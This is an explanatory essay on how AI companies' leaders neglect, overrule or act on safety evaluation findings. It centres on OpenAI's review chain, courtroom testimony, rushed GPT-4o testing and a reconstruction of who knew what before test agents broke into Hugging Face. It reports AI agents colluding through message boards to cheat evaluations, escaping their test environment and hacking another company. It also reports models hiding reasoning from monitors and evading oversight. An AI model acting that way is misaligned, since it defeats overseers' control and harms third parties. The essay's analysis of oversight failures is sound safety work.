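# Why leaders of AI companies neglect safety evaluation findings, and what could change it

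## What does it mean for leaders to neglect a safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation tests what harm an AI model could do or help someone else do, or whether the model behaves as its developer intended. Companies that develop large AI models do most of this testing shortly before release and some of it during training. Specialist staff run the tests, while the leadership (the chief executive, other senior executives and the board of directors) decides whether to continue training and whether to release the model to the public. Results usually reach leaders through several people and at least one written summary. Leaders neglect a result when they fail to examine it, which can happen in several ways and need not involve bad faith.

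### What developers test and what they publish

Some evaluations test whether a model has a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company measured the hacking skill of its model GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in September 2026. The testers began with ExploitBench, a standard set of exercises in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen the answers in its training data. So the testers built a new set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

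Other evaluations measure how a model behaves, since a model that can break into a computer may not do so. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking exercise and added security systems as bait, which a model could attack instead of solving the task. With its usual safeguards switched off, Sol attacked them in 56% of the tests that simulated the original exercise, while Astra never did.

Either kind of result counts as a finding. So does a warning from staff about how the company runs its tests, for instance when someone writes in a memo that three days was too short.

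The public learns of findings mainly from the system card, a document that the developer publishes with the model (some companies call it a model card). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics from health advice to deception and includes tests by outsiders such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It also includes unfavourable findings. Developers can watch for bad behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and the card reports that this works less well on Astra than on Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Cards can also change after publication. Nineteen days after release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it found that it had set the test up wrongly. A card comes out with the model, too late to inform the decision to release it, so that decision has to rely on internal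 reports.

The contents and recipients of those internal reports depend on the developer's safety framework, which sets out in writing which risks it tests for, what results require safeguards, and who decides. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit of governments and developers in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework got 34% and the median was 18%. The scores were low partly because most of the companies write "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as serious as pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto. The scores measure only the documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

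### From the tester to the board

OpenAI is more explicit than most about who decides, so its chain is convenient to follow. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether a model can supply sensitive information at each of five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release. Suppose a tester has just run this test on a new model.

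The tester has every question, answer and score from the evaluation. OpenAI has set in advance an "indicative threshold", the score at which it considers a model possibly dangerous. A model that scores this high may have reached one of two levels of ability. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must not release it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical level brings an unprecedented kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. The tester can see whether the score reaches the threshold but has no power to delay the model's development or release.

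Next, somebody writes a Capabilities Report, which contains the results of all the automated tests and any "noteworthy observations" on how to interpret them. OpenAI does not specify who writes it, but presumably it is whoever leads the testing team. This is the first step where information gets left out, because thousands of answers will not fit into a report and the lead has to judge what is noteworthy. The lead does not decide on the release either.

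The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior people from across the company. The group weighs all the evidence, including how far it trusts the test. It can conclude that the model has reached the dangerous level or, even if the score is above the threshold, that it has not. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a round of attacks by human experts. If the model has reached the dangerous level, the group also receives a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. It then recommends, with reasons, releasing the model, gathering more evidence about the safeguards, or strengthening them. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

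The group's recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and may reject the group's advice or decide without the group. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The framework does not require the chief executive to read the Capabilities Report, so a chief executive who reads only the recommendation is using the system as OpenAI designed it.

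The last stage is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can request further reports and review the executives' decisions. When OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent, it said company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. So unless the directors ask for more, they learn about a test from the people whose decisions they oversee, after the tester's data has become a report, then a recommendation, then a briefing.

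Some of that shrinkage is unavoidable, because no chief executive can read thousands of transcripts before every release. OpenAI also has a few ways around the chain. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, and may report a suspected breach of the framework. The group can also fast-track an urgent risk. Findings do still reach leaders. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and by 1 September it had decided that Astra was at the Critical level.

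These rules date from April 2025, and they are changing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote later to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union, still refers readers to them for who decides. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

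One weakness in OpenAI's 2025 rules is the timing of tests. The rules require tests before deployment, but during development only if the company's own forecasts suggest a severe risk. For Astra, OpenAI added alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as intended) that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still writing the rules for this requirement.

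Other developers arrange the top of the chain differently. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues compared, Anthropic was the only company to describe in detail something like an executive risk officer, a senior person whose job is to manage risk. Google DeepMind's framework had no equivalent role.

### Neglected findings and overruled ones

An invented case shows what can go wrong along such a chain. A developer plans to release a model on 1 March. One of its testers is studying whether people with basic training in biology can rescue a failed laboratory culture more often with the model's help than with a search engine. Rescuing a culture is a step toward making a weapon. If done properly, the study would take three weeks and show that the model doubles their success rate.

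Leaders can also neglect a safety evaluation by letting testing be skipped or cut short. For example, a company might bring a release forward and leave five days for a study, so that half of the participants never finish and there is too little data to show anything. This is neglect even though there was no finding to ignore, because leaders set the release date and the testing budget, and OpenAI's framework gives them the task of providing the resources for the work.

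A finding can also fail to reach a company's leaders. Suppose a study is completed, but the team lead has eleven other results to report and summarizes it as "some uplift, in line with expectations". The internal review group recommends release based on that summary. The chief executive never learns that the success rate doubled, though they would have wanted to know.

Leaders can also neglect a finding by not reading it. For example, the doubled rate may be on page two of a report in the chief executive's inbox, and she approves the release from her phone after reading only the subject line.

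A safety finding can go unanswered even after a leader reads it. She is worried and replies that it should be discussed, but nobody has the job of arranging the discussion, so it never takes place. The model is released on the planned date because no one stopped it.

Overruling a finding is different from neglecting it. Suppose she reads page two and calls in two biologists from outside the company, who tell her that rescuing a culture is far from the hardest step and that the participants would have failed at the next one. She writes down why she finds this convincing and approves the release. The tester still thinks she is wrong, but they both know the result and disagree about it.

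Overruling a finding is not automatically more respectable than neglecting it. The biologists a leader consulted may be mistaken, or she may have picked them because she knew what they would say. A leader who understands a danger and accepts it on other people's behalf may deserve more blame than one who never heard of it. Yet somebody has to be able to overrule findings, because tests raise false alarms, and a developer that obeyed every alarm would be handing its decisions to whoever designs the tests. Overruling can also be hard to distinguish from neglect, because a leader can easily say "we considered it" afterwards about a message that nobody answered. A reasonable check is whether the leader can state what the finding was and why it did not change the decision, preferably in a note from before the release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar rule, under which the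 company documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning might stop holding.

Distinguishing these cases matters because they need different remedies. A rule that blocks release until the tests are complete would have helped when the study got five days, but not when the finding was cut to half a sentence, because those tests were complete. In that case, the company needed a second way to report the result to its leaders, so that they did not depend on one busy person's summary. A second report would not help if the chief executive does not open her reports. The company could instead require her to sign for what she has read, or examine what she gains by not knowing. Unanswered findings need a deadline and a named person responsible for replying. None of these remedies would have changed the case in which the chief executive overruled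 the finding, because she had the full result in time and responded to it. Changing that outcome would require persuading her about the biology or giving someone else the power to stop the release.

Outsiders can seldom tell which kind of neglect they are seeing. In all five versions of the invented case, the system card could include the same statement that the model did not reach the company's threshold for biological risk. Missing documents are just as ambiguous. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. Even if the group is right, outsiders still don't know whether OpenAI never made the assessment,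 made it and set it aside, or gave it to executives who read it and chose not to release it.

A company's published reasons can help a little in showing whether its leaders neglected a safety finding or disagreed about its importance. OpenAI disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor and gave two reasons for releasing it anyway. The evasion appeared largely in tests where staff had instructed the model to evade, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Critics who find these reasons weak can openly dispute the company's judgment. OpenAI's framework commits it to publishing the scope of its tests, the results and its reasoning, with room to redact or summarise, but doesn't require it to disclose which executives received which reports or when. Distinguishing neglect from disagreement therefore requires dated internal records or testimony from people who were there.

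## Which cases are on record, and what do they show?

Outsiders know of only a handful of cases in enough detail to judge whether leaders neglected a finding, and nearly all concern OpenAI. The best evidence came out in court in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, when former staff and directors testified under oath. Journalists supply most of the rest, usually from employees who spoke anonymously. Accounts of leaders acting on a finding come mainly from the companies themselves.

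### The review that Altman called unnecessary

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it roughly $38 million before he broke with its other founders. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft, claiming that they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission in order to enrich themselves. Safety was part of that mission, so his lawyers had good reason to look for skipped safety reviews. Musk also had a commercial interest in winning, because he runs a competing developer, xAI. OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

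The testimony on safety reviews concerned the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), an internal body, separate from the board of directors, that reviewed OpenAI's models before release in the GPT-4 period. On 6 May 2026 the court played a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her the legal department saw no need for a new model to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, that was true, she said "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, and found that he and Altman were saying different things. To be safe, she made sure that the DSB reviewed the model.

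So by Murati's account, the review took place, and at most Altman tried to skip it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further in court, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. When Molo asked David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits, how a board should view this, Schizer answered that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Molo had asked him to assume the facts, so his answer isn't evidence that the model was released without a review. If Murati was speaking of the same model, as seems likely, her testimony contradicts Molo's claim.

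A written record supports part of her story. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote a long memo to his fellow directors about Altman's conduct. Gizmodo, summarising an investigation by *The New Yorker*, says that Sutskever described Altman telling Murati that safety approvals were less necessary than she thought and citing the general counsel. When Murati asked him, the general counsel said he was "confused where sam got that impression". Sutskever wrote this before Musk sued, so nobody made the story up for the trial. But he was describing a conversation between other people and may have heard about it from Murati, so he is not really a second witness.

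Peters writes that Altman lied to Murati, but the quoted testimony establishes only that what he told her was wrong. He may have misunderstood Kwon, or taken a lawyer's tentative remark for a ruling. Murati's other testimony makes an innocent mistake harder to believe. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that she complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether she had found him candid by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said "not always". Whether he was lying or mistaken made no difference to the model's safety, because in either case the DSB would not have seen the model if Murati had taken him at his word.

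Altman testified six days later. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and the former director Helen Toner to attack his credibility. He replied that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) adds that he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest. In Bloomberg Government's account, Molo asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, and Altman said he had heard people say that. These reports include only his general denial in response to the detailed sworn account, and no answer to the specific point about Kwon and the DSB.

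### GPT-4 in India

In the other, earlier episode, the review does seem to have come too late. Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, by the end on a team that studied the risks of human-level AI. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness on 7 May, and she testified that Microsoft had used GPT-4 in Bing in India before the DSB had reviewed the model.

Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, had already described the Indian test in a book about OpenAI. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, Microsoft ran the test without approval from the safety committee it shared with OpenAI, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. The summary also describes how, in the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved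 only one. Gizmodo has what looks like a less precise version of the same story, in which Altman said that a safety panel had approved GPT-4, and a director asked for the paperwork and found that it had not.

If these accounts are right, two things went wrong with the test in India. First, people there used the model before the reviewers had finished with it, which is neglect by skipped testing. But Microsoft ran the test, and OpenAI's leaders neglected the review only if they knew about the test in time to object. The second failure was OpenAI's alone, because nobody there told its directors about the missed review, so they could not respond to it. Toner's discovery suggests that the directors could learn a good deal by asking for documents, at least when they knew which ones to ask for.

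Press accounts sometimes conflate the two episodes. In *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report on the trial, former director Tasha McCauley testifies that Altman wrongly said the lawyers had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review "before its launch in India". This combines the conversation Murati described with Microsoft's earlier test of GPT-4. The testimony is evidence of one review that Altman wrongly said was unnecessary and another that took place after the model was in use, though someone counting headlines could easily arrive at three or four skipped reviews.

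Campbell is a fairly credible witness because some of her evidence did not help the side that called her. She said that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's. She had also signed the letter asking for Altman's return when the directors dismissed him in November 2023. She said she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She told the jury that OpenAI had closed both of its long-term safety teams and that about half of her team left the company instead of taking other jobs there. Her testimony about the teams is evidence of what OpenAI was willing to fund, but it does not show that any leader ignored a particular result.

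For this episode, too, Altman's general denial of dishonesty is the nearest thing to a reply in the reports of his testimony.

### What the verdict left open

The court never decided whether any of this testimony was true, including Murati's account of Altman's conduct. On 18 May, after three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that they did not rule on the merits. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict for OpenAI, according to *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026). PBS (2026) reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

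The trial also produced a remark that is weak evidence of neglect, though people have quoted it as proof that AI executives do not read safety documents. In late April, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, was questioning Musk about OpenAI's safety procedures and asked whether he knew anything about its "safety card", meaning its system card. Musk smiled and said, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" The remark looks bad for the head of a company that publishes such documents itself. But Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* points out that "safety card" is an informal name and that xAI calls its own documents "model cards". Musk may have known those well and not recognised the phrase, or he may have been joking at the expense of a hostile lawyer. The question was also about a competitor's documents, so even complete ignorance would not show that he had neglected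 a finding at xAI.

Just before that, Savitt had asked about OpenAI's procedures, and Musk replied that a company seeking profit could not be safe. He judged OpenAI by its incentives and did not discuss its tests. He later acknowledged that xAI also seeks profit.

### Testing against a launch date

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI spent a single week testing GPT-4o, the model that powered ChatGPT, for catastrophic risks ahead of its planned May release. Nobody disputes the length of the testing, which the *Washington Post* reported that July in an article the Sun Journal also carried. The story attracted attention because OpenAI had promised the White House a year earlier that it would test new models rigorously, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply the original version of its Preparedness Framework.

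Three anonymous people familiar with the matter told the *Post* that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet the launch date the company's leaders had set. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. Employees had complained about the schedule, although they expected the model to pass.

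OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said on the record that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but admitted that the launch had been stressful. She said that OpenAI had held back some of the model's audio and visual features to continue its safety work, and that it would allow more time in future. A member of the testing team, also anonymous, said that a week had been enough to finish the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". He said he had seen the problem coming in April and had agreed with company leaders, including Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version it had already tested if the new model produced an alarming result. The team then rehearsed for several weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could start as soon as the model was ready. He still called it "not the best way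 to do it".

The party is weak evidence, since companies book rooms before they know whether a product will be finished. The fallback is the strongest point in OpenAI's favour. A company that has announced a launch will find it very hard to accept a bad result, and a tested substitute makes that much easier. But the fallback could only help with problems that appeared within the week and that somebody recognised in time. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results, so OpenAI's leaders shortened both the testing and the review. Neither the critics nor OpenAI named a danger that the testers missed because they had only a week. GPT-4o is therefore a mild case of neglect through shortened testing, and even that depends on whether one believes the tester who said a week was enough.

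Two former employees made broader complaints under their own names. Jan Leike, who had led one of OpenAI's safety teams, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described safety work that was "rushed and not very solid" because the company was trying to meet a shipping date. Saunders left before the GPT-4o tests, so his complaint suggests that GPT-4o was not the only rushed launch. Neither man pointed to a result that the leaders had failed to examine.

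Held's promise of more time does not seem to have lasted. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. The newspaper's sources, too, were mostly anonymous. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That is a reasonable answer for some tests, since a computer can put ten thousand questions to a model overnight, but automation can't shorten a study in which volunteers spend three weeks growing cells. The number of days alone doesn't show whether OpenAI neglected anything. One would also need to know which tests it dropped or cut down when the schedule shrank.

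### Complaints from inside in November 2026

The most recent complaints are broader and much less specific. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the models had proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

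The article has attracted attention mainly for a single claim near the end, that executives have become "out of touch" with the severity of the risks. Mills attributes the claim to "multiple" employees of frontier AI companies, not to all two dozen sources, and doesn't say how many employees made it or which companies and executives they meant. The employees are all anonymous. They had some reason to be, since OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers the month before, and the three warned of a "chilling" effect on other staff, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026).

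The employees were also making two different complaints. One was that executives are out of touch, which would be neglect if they do not know how bad the test results are. Researchers and employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Executives who did that might understand the results and release the model anyway, which would be overruling the results. An employee could hold both views, about different executives or about the same one at different times. The article does not describe any particular result that would show which complaint was right.

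The leaders had heard of the danger in general. Altman publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development as the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written an essay about pacing the development of the most advanced models, and his head of alignment quoted it in September while warning that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. None of this shows that Altman or Amodei had read the test results that worried their own staff.

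In reply to Axios, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Neither reply, as Mills reports it, addresses the charge that executives are out of touch. That charge would be hard to answer in a press statement, because the obvious rebuttal would be to show which results the executives had read and when.

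### Cases in which leaders acted

Leaders sometimes change course because of a finding, and OpenAI's leaders did so at least twice in 2026. In August, the company paused training and evaluation work and disclosed its concern about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. That finding very quickly reached the people who could stop work, and then the public.

The second decision came in September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). The *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. This is the clearest case on record of leaders heeding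 a finding, because a named official cited test results as the reason and the company gave up a product it had meant to sell within weeks. It is still unclear who made the decision, or how long the result took to reach them. Shelving the release also doesn't determine what the company does with the model internally, which is the point Anthropic's spokesperson made.

Anthropic's own example is harder to assess. The spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous quantity of text, so a delay there can be expensive. But Mills doesn't name the model or say how long the delay lasted. Anthropic's leaders may well have been responding to an evaluation finding, or they may have been following a plan, unrelated to any evaluation, to strengthen the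 company's defences before training anything larger.

The trial also supplied some evidence on this side. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified about releases that OpenAI had delayed. Murati's intervention over the DSB belongs here as well as among the failures, because she was a senior executive who heard that a review was unnecessary, doubted it, took the time to check, and got the review done.

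These cases show that leaders do sometimes look at safety findings. But OpenAI made both of its decisions while it was revising its safety rules because of its model's break-in at Hugging Face. Executives who have just had to explain a break-in probably read their test results with unusual care. We don't know whether they would have paused work or shelved a model in a year without such an incident.

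### Why the record cannot give a rate

When leaders act on a safety finding, it rarely makes the news. Suppose a tester discovers that a model will help with a dangerous task if someone asks in Portuguese. Her manager tells an executive, the engineers fix it, and the model comes out a day late. Nobody has a reason to tell a journalist. GPT-6.1 Astra was an exception because the leaders cancelled a whole release, which was big enough news to prompt the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Most successful responses to a finding are more like the Portuguese fix, and outsiders will never hear of them.

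Some kinds of neglect stay hidden more easily than others. A whole team notices when its three-week study has to finish in five days, but when a chief executive leaves page two of a report unread, almost nobody notices, not even the person who wrote it. This may be why the cases from the trial and from GPT-4o all involve reviews that somebody skipped, tried to skip or hurried, and why hardly any involve a report that a leader received and never opened. The cases therefore don't show that leaders usually read what they receive, and unread reports may be the most common form of neglect.

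Nearly all the cases on record are OpenAI's, although Campbell thought xAI's approach to safety was probably worse. This has a similar explanation. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put its former executives under oath and made their old memos public. No comparable lawsuit has exposed the internal records of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. After the break-in at Hugging Face, reporters obtained emails in which employees had worried about poor monitoring during tests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users, the public could see the fault, and OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. A developer that has had neither a lawsuit nor a public accident will have a much shorter record, however its leaders behave.

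The lawsuit also shaped which evidence came out. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy, so they asked at length about what he had said to whom and had little reason to ask what GPT-4 Turbo's safety tests had found. As a result, there is sworn testimony about a conversation between two executives but almost none about the test results the DSB would have reviewed.

The most serious gap is that no one knows the total number of findings that each developer's leaders should have examined. Suppose testers at one developer produce 200 findings in a year and its leaders neglect 10 of them, or 5%. Testers at a second developer produce only 20, and its leaders also neglect 10, or half. If each neglected finding has a one in ten chance of reaching the press, the public will hear of about one case at each company and won't be able to tell which neglects a larger share. At a third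 developer, which barely tests at all, staff produce four findings and the leaders neglect all of them. That developer will probably have no reported cases that year, so it will look like the safest of the three.

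## Who knew what before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most precisely dated case on record. OpenAI was running a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym on several models. Its agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task with its own tools) escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, mainly to learn how to cheat on the evaluation. Most of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Six weeks later, OpenAI published a technical report that dates many of the agents' actions to the minute. The report names no employees, referring instead to "an internal team" or "responders", but it gives enough dates to reconstruct roughly who knew what and when.

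### Late May: a team sees the message board

The agents were supposed to work alone, many of them offline. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it on Artifactory, an internal server from which agents downloaded software. Other agents began leaving notes too, and the server became a message board. On 26 May, agents used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, more than six weeks before the break-in, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed several cases of forbidden internet access.

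OpenAI doesn't say which team this was or whether it told anyone. The team may have thought the notes were just a curiosity, or it may have told a manager who did nothing. Either way, the leaders who handled the next serious incident, in July, did not know about the message board, so the finding was undelivered to them.

Other staff may have seen agents do the same thing elsewhere. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a nearly abandoned programming wiki for about two months to swap tips for cheating on evaluations. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. The independent researchers who discovered the activity inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down, apparently by June. If the researchers are right, some employees knew before the break-in that agents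 were also using public websites as message boards.

It is harder to tell whether executives knew. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had been aware of the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied only that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and did not say when it had learned of the wiki. But the employees spoke in September, so the weeks they described may have begun after the break-in.

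### 27 June: on-call staff let the evaluation run

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's research network for open connections. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

The staff investigated the alert and found the right cause, but they underestimated its importance. What they had learned about the message board also did not reach the leaders who needed it eight days later.

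The advice is easier to understand given that on-call security staff who see something scanning the company's network usually want to know whether an intruder has got in. In this case the scanning came from the company's own models, during a hacking test with some of their safeguards deliberately switched off, and staff may have found that reassuring. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, saying that such behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety and security incidents.

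### 4 to 7 July: the restart

Late on 4 July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went offline. The next day responders found an unauthorised user on the server and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They shut the server down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found, and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

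OpenAI says that the existence of the message board, and the significance of the agents' communication, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This most naturally means that nobody told these leaders, but it would also be true if a leader had the June report and never opened it, or read it and did not see why it mattered. OpenAI doesn't say which leaders it means. They may have been the heads of the security team, and the statement doesn't cover what anyone above them knew.

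The missing information would have changed the diagnosis. Leaders who knew only that someone had taken over a server would reasonably treat the problem as faulty software, which they could patch before carrying on. If they had also known that agents had been cooperating for weeks, they would have had to ask whether the model itself had learned this behaviour, in which case repairing the server would not help for long. OpenAI later found that the model had learned it. The research model had been in training while the message board was open, and training had sometimes rewarded it for getting around its restrictions. Rebuilding the server also wiped the board, so anyone who looked at the new server on 7 July would have seen nothing wrong.

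Still, the restart was partly a misjudgement. The responders revoked the agents' credentials, so they presumably knew or suspected that OpenAI's own agents had taken over the server. That alone was a good reason to keep a hacking evaluation off for longer than two days.

### 11 to 20 July: Hugging Face finds out first

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI did not notice. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

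OpenAI began investigating on 19 July, after an alert about the agents' attacks on its own systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and OpenAI realised that both companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

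During the break-in, nobody had a finding to pass on. The monitoring systems failed to alert even the researchers running the evaluation, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it already had software for reading agents' reasoning and flagging misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these evaluations. If leaders knew about this gap and left it open, that resembles neglect through skipped testing.

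OpenAI stopped ExploitGym the same day it made the connection, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model. Teams from across the company reported regularly to executives. Leaders acted once they had the full picture, which is some evidence that they hadn't acted earlier because the findings never reached them. The evidence is fairly weak, because by then another company had publicly reported the attack and OpenAI could hardly have carried on.

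### The emails to executives

In September the *New York Times* reported that two employees had warned OpenAI's top executives months before the break-in. In emails that the newspaper saw, they worried that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing (article copied in the *Straits Times*, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards (passage reproduced in Marcus, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, 2026).

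The executives did reply to the employees, although the article's headline says that OpenAI "ignored" them. They must have read enough of the warning to refuse, and they gave speed as their reason for not changing course. The finding therefore looks more overruled than unanswered, even though a release date doesn't address a worry about monitoring. The executives had heard the objection and could have dealt with it, and their judgement proved wrong.

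*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) summarises the article in Chinese and includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also acknowledged that it needed to improve its safety work faster, and said it had slowed some of its research. In the reply as 杨 reports it, Pusateri does not dispute that the employees sent the emails or that the executives answered as they did.

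Employees also told the *New York Times* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman, the chief executive, was not deeply involved. This makes it plausible that Altman never saw the emails, but it does not establish that Brockman or Stuckey answered them.

The emails look prescient because OpenAI later admitted to much the same gap. Its monitoring software was not running on the evaluations in which the agents broke out. We don't know whether the two employees had asked for that software in particular or had a more general worry. Five people told Reuters that staff had been raising concerns about OpenAI's security practices since before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Executives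 who have heard warnings about poor security for four years may find the latest one easier to set aside.

### How far up the failures went

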